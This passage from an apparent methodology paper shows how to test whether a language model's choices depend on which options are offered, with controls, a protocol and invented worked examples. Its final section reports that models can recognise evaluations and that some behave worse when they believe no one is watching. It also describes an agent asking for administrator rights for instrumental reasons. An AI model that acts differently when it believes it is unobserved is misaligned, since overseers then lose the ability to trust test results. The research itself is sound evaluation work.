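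Clone invariance also conflicts with Luce's axiom. In the example with weights 2 and 1, clone invariance requires the ratio of A's probability to the original B's to change from 2:1 to 6:1 when the copies are added. A developer who wants clones not to affect the probabilities of other options therefore has to accept some menu dependence.

The layer could even violate regularity. Suppose A and B both have weight 1, and someone adds a badly worded paraphrase of B with weight 0.1. If the layer treats the paraphrase as a full clone, it halves the weights of B and the paraphrase, and A's probability rises from 50 to about 65 percent. Adding a poor option would then lower the probability of the option it resembles, which is the reverse of the usual decoy effect.

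### Shifts in the machinery and shifts in goals

In the Jev study, adding a news topic to the list of labels did not change the right label for a bank customer's request. A model whose only goal was to find that label would have no reason to change the odds it assigned. The shift therefore shows that how the model turns a list into probabilities depends on the menu, but it does not show that the model's goal does.

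What the model infers from the menu could explain some of the other shifts. The model may infer from a more specific label that a broader one wasn't meant to cover a particular request, just as the customer inferred something about the steak from seeing frog's legs on the menu. Unrelated padding provides no such information, so this can't explain why it made Jev less accurate.

The same mechanism could affect a test of preferences. Suppose adding "report the user" shifts a model's log-odds of a full answer versus a refusal by 0.2 nats. Jev's log-odds shifted that far when the added label was irrelevant, so the shift alone wouldn't show that the model has a preference about reporting. The experimenter would need to measure, as a baseline, how far an irrelevant option shifts the same model's log-odds on the same question. Jev's figures can't serve as that baseline for a chatbot or an agent.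 The next section describes an experiment that includes this measurement.

Stable odds are equally poor evidence of a coherent goal, because any system that scores each option separately will produce them, whatever the scores represent. One of Feng's reference programs scores each option by the words it shares with the text. It passed every menu test, although its accuracy was 49.9 percent.

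## Designing a menu-removal experiment and reading its results

A menu-removal experiment removes one option and measures how choices among the remaining options change. In the earlier example, a model can answer a risky request in full, refuse it, or report the user. If the model rarely reports the user but refuses less often once that option is removed, the option was affecting the choice between the other two. Identifying the cause of this effect takes some care, because removing an option also shortens the list, moves the other options, and may give the model information about the request.

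Researchers have tried parts of such an experiment on language models. Other parts are proposals that follow from the theory.

### Four ways to remove an option

| Method | What the model knows about the removed option | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mask it at output | It appears on the menu and looks available | Settled by arithmetic |
| Delete it from the prompt | Nothing | Tested |
| List it as unavailable | It exists, but the model can't choose it | Proposal |
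| Withdraw it in an environment | Depends on whether the model saw it earlier | Proposal |

Masking means letting the model read the whole menu and then blocking one answer. Suppose the model gives each option i a score zᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Blocking option r takes exp(zᵣ) out of the sum and changes nothing else, so for every remaining option:

P(i) after masking = P(i) / (1 − P(r))

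Masking an option raises all the remaining probabilities by the same factor, so their ratios don't change. If the model answers with probability 40 percent, refuses with 58 and reports with 2, masking "report" gives 40.8 percent for answering and 59.2 for refusing. Because the mask is applied after the model has read and scored the full menu, Luce's axiom and regularity hold whatever the model's preferences, and masking can't test menu dependence. It does predict the result of deleting "report" from the prompt, which should also give 40.8 and 59.2 percent if the rest of the menu has no effect on the odds of answering versus refusing.

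Masking can produce a false violation when answers are several words long. Suppose a model chooses "send report", "send draft" and "delete file" with probabilities of 30, 30 and 40 percent, so it writes "send" first 60 percent of the time. If the experimenter removes "send report" by blocking "report" only after the model has written "send", every answer that starts with "send" has to end in "draft". "Send draft" rises to 60 percent while "delete file" stays at 40, only because two of the answers share a first word. Scoring whole answers before masking avoids the problem.

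Deleting an option from the prompt can test for menu dependence if the model reads the options together. If the model scores each option separately, as the one in *Prism-1* by Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) does, deleting one can't change the relative odds of the others. An experimenter therefore needs to know how the system scores its options before interpreting the result.

Deleting an option changes both whether the model reads about it and whether the model can choose it, while listing it as unavailable changes only whether the model can choose it. The hiring experiment described earlier came close to listing an unavailable option when it added a strong candidate who had no work permit. But if the menu doesn't explain why an option is unavailable, the model may guess at the reason. It might infer that other users abused the report option, or that the operator doesn't want reports.

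When an agent acts in an environment, the experimenter can disable a tool or close off a step. The removal has to be effective. Disabling a web search tool removes very little if the agent can still fetch pages from the command line. It also matters when the agent finds out. Disabling the tool before the task begins resembles deletion, while disabling it halfway through shows how the agent responds to losing something it may have planned to use. Attempts to call the missing tool are also worth recording.

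### Controls

Deleting an option can change both the positions and the letters of those that remain. Teng and colleagues measured the two effects separately. When options kept their positions but exchanged letters, Gemma 4 12B changed 9.1 percent of its answers and Qwen3-8B changed 14.0 percent. When options moved but kept their letters, the models changed 12.0 and 22.7 percent. Every menu should therefore appear in each possible order equally often, with the letters assigned separately. Sorting the options alphabetically is not an adequate substitute, because reversing the alphabetical order still changed 7 to 9 percent of answers in versions of the two models trained on such questions.

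Buchanan and Foster measured position bias by offering two identical investments, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet almost always picked the same label. They suggest that this sensitivity also makes models' odds more likely to shift when options are added, but their published scores for the two problems correlate at only about 0.24 across the twelve models. Correcting for position is necessary, but it probably won't remove most of the menu effect.

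**Identical repeats.** Two calls with the same prompt can give different answers. Teng and colleagues searched for an irrelevant option that would move Jev's choice from one original option to another, and found one for 10.9 percent of questions. Repeating the identical question produced the same kind of change for 5.1 percent, so noise could account for nearly half of the apparent effect. For another commercial model, Mercury Decide, the figures were 16.0 percent with an irrelevant option and 1.5 percent with identical repeats.

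The experimenter should repeat the test with a paraphrase of the removed option. If "report the user" affects refusals because of what it means, then "alert the safety team about this user" should have a similar effect. The experimenter should also reword the options that remain, in case the original wording favours one of them.

Replacing the removed option with an irrelevant one, such as "print the request in capitals", keeps the list the same length. Several neutral options are better than one, because even irrelevant labels shifted the odds in the Jev study by Rajput and colleagues. The effect of "report the user" has to exceed the baseline set by the shifts these neutral options cause.

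A **lottery** is one proposed control. The experimenter tells the model that it can normally answer, refuse or report, and that a random draw decides whether reporting is open for this request. The prompts for both menus include this explanation and differ only in the result of the draw. The model therefore reads about reporting and has the same information about the request in both cases, and only the availability of reporting changes. The draw should actually take place, so that the prompt is true. To check that the model has understood, the experimenter can ask it in a separate session whether the result gives any information about the request.

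The answer format can force a model to make a choice it would otherwise decline. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, asked 13 models questions that had no answer, such as the mood of the replies to a post whose replies weren't visible. In 98 percent of its free-text answers, GPT-5.5 pointed out that it had no reply data. When a form required a sentiment value, it invented one in all 40 trials. Adding an "insufficient evidence" option helped only the frontier models, and all nine open-weight models ignored it. A "none of these" option is worth including, but the experimenter should also collect some free-text answers.

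The experimenter should also keep answers that aren't on the menu, since they may point to a norm. In PrefGraph's office benchmark, for example, GPT-4o-mini's refusals to pick a mild action pointed to one.

### The protocol

Steps 1 to 6 can follow the method that Rajput and colleagues tested, although they added labels to a classification question and did not study goals. Steps 7 and 8 are proposals.

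1. Write down what each explanation predicts, and freeze the prompts and the analysis code.
2. Run a pilot to find requests on which the model is undecided, then leave the pilot out of the results. Some requests look evenly split only by chance and will look less so the second time.
3. Offer the full menu and the reduced menu, along with versions that contain a paraphrase or a neutral replacement. If the test concerns rankings, include every pair.
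4. Ask each question in a fresh session and shuffle all the menus into one run. Rajput and colleagues ran out of credit after 210,505 calls and resumed about six hours later. Because they had shuffled the calls, the pause could not affect one menu more than another.
5. Repeat identical prompts throughout, and run the baseline again at the end in case the provider has changed the model. The Jev study spent 15,000 calls on this and found no drift.
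6. Average the answers for each request, and calculate uncertainty across requests. A hundred answers to one request show how the model treats that request, not requests in general. If shifts may run in opposite directions, the squared-excess statistic from the Jev study estimates their typical size.
7. Add the lottery statement to any menu effect that survives, or remove the option in an environment.
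8. Use the leading explanation to predict choices from new menus, and test the prediction on new requests.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | After removing an option the model rarely picks | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking | No change beyond noise | If a favourite goes, the next option in the ranking replaces it |
| Incomplete preferences | No change beyond noise | Removing A can make A-minus acceptable alongside B |
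| Mixture of rankings | No remaining option loses probability | If a favourite goes, its share passes to the next choice of each ranking that favoured it |
| Norm | Another option can lose probability | The change depends on what is available, and extends to new options that the norm covers |
| Menu information | Another option can lose probability | The change disappears when a lottery decides what is available |
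| Limited attention | Another option can lose probability | The change shrinks if the model has to describe every option before choosing |
| Position or wording artefact | Another option can lose probability | The change depends on order, exact words or the length of the list |

A single result will rarely identify one row, but a suitable control can separate any two of them.

| Explanations to separate | Control |
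|---|---|
| A fixed ranking, incomplete preferences or a mixture, from a norm, menu information, limited attention or an artefact | Remove a rarely chosen option. If another option then loses probability beyond the noise, a fixed ranking, incomplete preferences and a mixture all fail |
| A fixed ranking from incomplete preferences or a mixture | Add a small bonus to one of two equally popular options. A fixed ranking now settles the choice |
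| Incomplete preferences from a mixture | Remove A and leave several equally good, worse versions of it, along with B |
| A norm from menu information | Use the lottery statement |
| A norm from limited attention | Have the model describe every option first |
| A norm from an artefact | Use new options that the norm covers, in different words |
| Menu information from limited attention | State the relevant information outright on both menus |
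| Menu information from an artefact | Paraphrase the removed option, then replace it with a neutral one |
| Limited attention from an artefact | Compare the effect of changing the order with the effect of describing every option |

Incomplete preferences and a mixture are the hardest pair to tell apart. Suppose a model prefers A to A-minus, ranks neither against B, and chooses at random between acceptable options. A mixture that uses the ranking A, A-minus, B half the time and the ranking B, A, A-minus the other half gives the same choice probabilities on every menu drawn from these three options.

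Adding more versions of A to the menu can help distinguish a model that picks evenly among acceptable options from a fixed mixture. Suppose the menu has A, B and three worse versions of A that the model considers as good as each other. With A available, the model accepts only A and B and picks each half the time. When A is removed, the three worse versions become acceptable, so the model picks B only a quarter of the time. No fixed mixture allows B's probability to fall when another option is removed. The test fails if the model first chooses with equal odds between B and the A family, because B is then still picked half the time.

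Pooling data can also mislead, because a mixture of consistent choosers can look inconsistent. *Is Complexity the Problem? (2026)*, a paper on people's choices between snacks, warns that a researcher who ignores differences between people might attribute this apparent inconsistency to the difficulty of comparing the snacks. Someone testing a model under several system prompts should likewise analyse each prompt separately before combining the results.

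If a model overlooks options near the end of a list, limited attention and position bias are the same thing, and no control will separate them. Asking the model to describe every option changes the task, so the experimenter needs to ask for descriptions on both menus.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that a developer runs the experiment on a model that can answer, refuse or report. The developer asks about each of 50 requests 12 times per menu, which makes 600 calls per menu. For each request, a three-option menu appears twice in each of its six possible orders, and a two-option menu appears six times in each of its two.

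| Menu | Answer | Refuse | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report listed | 240 (40%) | 348 (58%) | 12 (2%) |
| Report deleted | 330 (55%) | 270 (45%) | |
| Neutral option in its place | 324 (54%) | 270 (45%) | 6 (1%) |
| Report paraphrased | 246 (41%) | 342 (57%) | 12 (2%) |
| Lottery leaves report open | 318 (53%) | 270 (45%) | 12 (2%) |
| Lottery closes report | 324 (54%) | 276 (46%) | |

Deleting the report option lowers refusals from 58 to 45 percent, whereas masking it would have raised them to 59 percent. If the drop is real, it violates regularity, so no fixed mixture of rankings can explain it. The model's usual choice also switches from refusing to answering.

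To find the uncertainty, the developer calculates the change in refusals separately for each of the 50 requests. Suppose these changes have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The standard error of their average is then 25 / √50, or about 3.5 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the estimate of 13 points is roughly 6 to 20. The developer also runs the "report listed" menu again at the end and gets 57 percent refusals, so drift isn't responsible.

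The position of "refuse" in the list doesn't explain the effect either. With the report option listed, the model refused 118, 114 and 116 times out of 200 when "refuse" came first, second and third. When a neutral option replaced the report option, the list still had three options but the model refused 45 percent of the time, so the length of the list isn't the cause. The paraphrase had almost the same effect as the original wording.

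Three explanations remain, and they make different predictions about the lottery menus:

- If *reading* about reports makes the model cautious, for example by bringing out a cautious persona, refusals should be near 58 percent on both, because both prompts mention reporting.
- If a norm responds to which actions are *available*, refusals should be near 58 percent when reporting is open and near 45 percent when it is closed.
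- If the model normally treats the option as a sign that the request is suspicious, refusals should be near 45 percent on both, because the prompt says that reporting is a standard option.

The results are 45 and 46 percent, as the third explanation predicts. The developer should compare the two changes directly rather than just note that one is statistically significant and the other isn't. Deleting the option changed the refusal rate by 13 points, and closing it by lottery changed the rate by 1 point in the other direction, so the two effects differ by 14 points. If that difference has a standard deviation of 32 points across requests, its confidence interval runs from about 5 to 23 points.

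The lottery statement might have lowered refusals for some other reason, such as making the prompt look like an experiment. So the developer tests another prediction on 50 new requests. This time the prompt says staff have checked the user's identity and purpose. If the report option raises refusals by making requests look suspicious, it should now have little effect. The model refuses 186 times out of 600 (31 percent) with the option and 180 times (30 percent) without it. Refusals are still common enough that a 13-point drop could have shown up when the option was removed. A cautious persona that appears whenever the prompt mentions reports would have produced that drop.

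The best diagnosis is that the model infers something about the request from the menu, but its goal in refusing could be either to prevent harm or to avoid blame from someone who is watching. Telling these goals apart would require one prompt in which the request is plainly harmless but a reviewer will read the answer, and another in which the request is plainly harmful but no reviewer will read it.

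The number of calls adds up as follows:

| Stage | Calls |
|---|---|
| Pilot: 200 requests, 10 calls each | 2,000 |
| Six menus, 600 calls each | 3,600 |
| Repeat of the "report listed" menu | 600 |
| Follow-up: two menus, 600 calls each | 1,200 |
| Total | 7,400 |

With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 10-point change 80 percent of the time takes (2.8 × 25 / 10)² = 49 requests, and detecting a 5-point change takes 196. At 12 calls per menu, sampling noise alone can produce a standard deviation of 20 points. More calls per menu would reduce that noise but not the real differences between requests.

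### Means and ends

Removing a *later* option can show why a model chose an earlier one. Suppose an agent can ask for administrator rights before starting a job. Asking takes some time, but the rights let it install a faster program later. In 100 trials (the numbers are again invented), it asks for the rights 84 times. When the experimenter tells it at the start that it won't be able to install the program, it asks only 12 times in 100. So in most of the first set of trials, the agent asked for the rights in order to install the program.

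An observer who recorded only the first step would find this puzzling. The menu is "ask" or "don't ask" both times, but the agent's usual choice has changed. The puzzle disappears if we treat whole plans as the options:

- Ask for rights, then install the program.
- Ask for rights, then work without the program.
- Don't ask for rights.

Closing the installation step removes the agent's favourite plan, so the agent chooses another. Contraction consistency (Property α) allows this because it applies only when the option the agent originally chose is still on the menu. An agent would violate it by not asking for rights when all three plans were open, then asking once the first was removed.

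Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give a formula for choices between unfinished plans. They were studying how an AI system can learn a person's goals, but the formula applies equally well to an agent. The chooser scores a stretch of states and actions by adding up the rewards along the way, and then adding the value it expects from the state s_T where the stretch ends:

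score = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T)

Here r represents what the chooser wants, and V reflects what it believes will happen next. Suppose asking for rights lowers the agent's score by 1, finishing the job with the faster program adds 10, and finishing without it adds 4. Asking scores −1 + 10 = 9 and not asking scores 4, so the agent asks. Closing the installation step lowers the score for asking to −1 + 4 = 3, so the agent stops asking, even though its goal r hasn't changed. Marklund and Van Roy make the same point about chess, where a player may want to capture the queen only because doing so helps them win.

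The result is easier to interpret if the agent stops asking for the rights, because that shows it wanted them at least partly for the installation. If it keeps asking, it may want the rights for their own sake, but it may also expect to use them for something else or be asking out of habit. To conclude that the agent values the rights in themselves, the experimenter would have to remove every other use the agent might foresee.

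The agent also has to know about the closure before it makes the first choice. Announcing any restriction might make the agent ask for less, so as a control, the experimenter can announce the closure of an irrelevant step, such as changing the colour scheme. The final-round version of Mikaelson and colleagues' points game, described earlier, was a test of this kind because it removed any chance to earn points later.

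### Goals, beliefs and untested outcomes

Different goals can fit the same choices even when the experiment runs perfectly, just as several rankings can fit the same reversals under limited attention. Mistaken beliefs make the problem worse. Marklund and Van Roy imagine a person guiding a robot to treasure on a grid. If the person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, they may send it left. An observer who assumes the person knows the map will conclude that they value the left edge.

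Their formula avoids this error by estimating r and V separately. They prove that, under two assumptions about how choices between stretches reflect preferences over whole futures, any r and V that explain all those choices contain the right goal, even if the beliefs are false. The theorem covers preferences between every pair of stretches, far more than an experiment could collect.

Beliefs and utilities are hard to separate with ordinary amounts of data. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, fitted a model with separate beliefs and utilities to simulated choices under uncertainty. Raising the utility of an outcome had much the same effect as raising its probability, so the choices barely narrowed down either. Replacing some of these choices with gambles with known probabilities should have helped in theory, but reduced the uncertainty about utilities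 by less than 1 percent. The method also doesn't cover a chooser with incomplete preferences, because it assumes that a single number represents each option's value.

Asking about the beliefs directly is more promising. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then look for the utilities that best explain the decision given those probabilities. In the report example, the developer could ask the model how likely each request is to be malicious, with and without the report option. If the estimate rises when the option is available, that supports the diagnosis. But the model may not base its choice on the probabilities it states.

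The results cover only the options the experimenter offered, as with Andrews's guarantee for budget tests. An experiment on answering, refusing and reporting doesn't show whether the model would delete a log if it could. If a norm correctly predicted the model's choices from new menus, it gives some grounds for a guess, but those grounds get weaker the less the untested option resembles the tested ones.

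### When the model recognises the test

Models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models a total of 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. A model's score was the probability that it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family.

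These scores measure models' ability to recognise tests when asked. They don't show that models wonder unprompted whether they're being tested, or that they change their behaviour as a result. A model's written reasoning can't settle either question, because *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models (2026)* points out that models probably recognise some tests without mentioning it.

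The evidence on behaviour is mixed. The same paper reports that when Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress thoughts of being tested, the model sometimes became more likely to misbehave. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models (2026)* cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models (2026)* found that all the models it studied represent tests and real use differently internally. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because a frontier model so often said it was being tested.

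A model that recognizes it is being tested can undermine a menu-removal experiment in two ways. If every menu seems equally test-like to the model, the comparison between menus is still fair, but the results may not apply to real use. If one menu seems more test-like than another, the comparison is unreliable. For example, the option "Report the user" might look like bait, and a lottery statement certainly sounds like part of an experiment.

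The experimenter can measure this by showing the prompts to separate copies of the model and asking which ones look like tests. The copies must be separate because the question itself would suggest a test to the copies making the choices. If the separate copies flag 80 percent of the lottery prompts but only 40 percent of the ordinary ones, the lottery result in the worked example would be hard to interpret. The diagnosis would then rest mainly on the follow-up about verified users, provided that the separate copies flagged those prompts equally often with and without the report option.

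An operator could also vary the menu at random in ordinary use. For example, when gradually introducing a new tool, it could give the tool to a random half of its agents and compare how the two halves use the existing tools. The requests would be real, but the operator could only withhold options that its users can safely do without.
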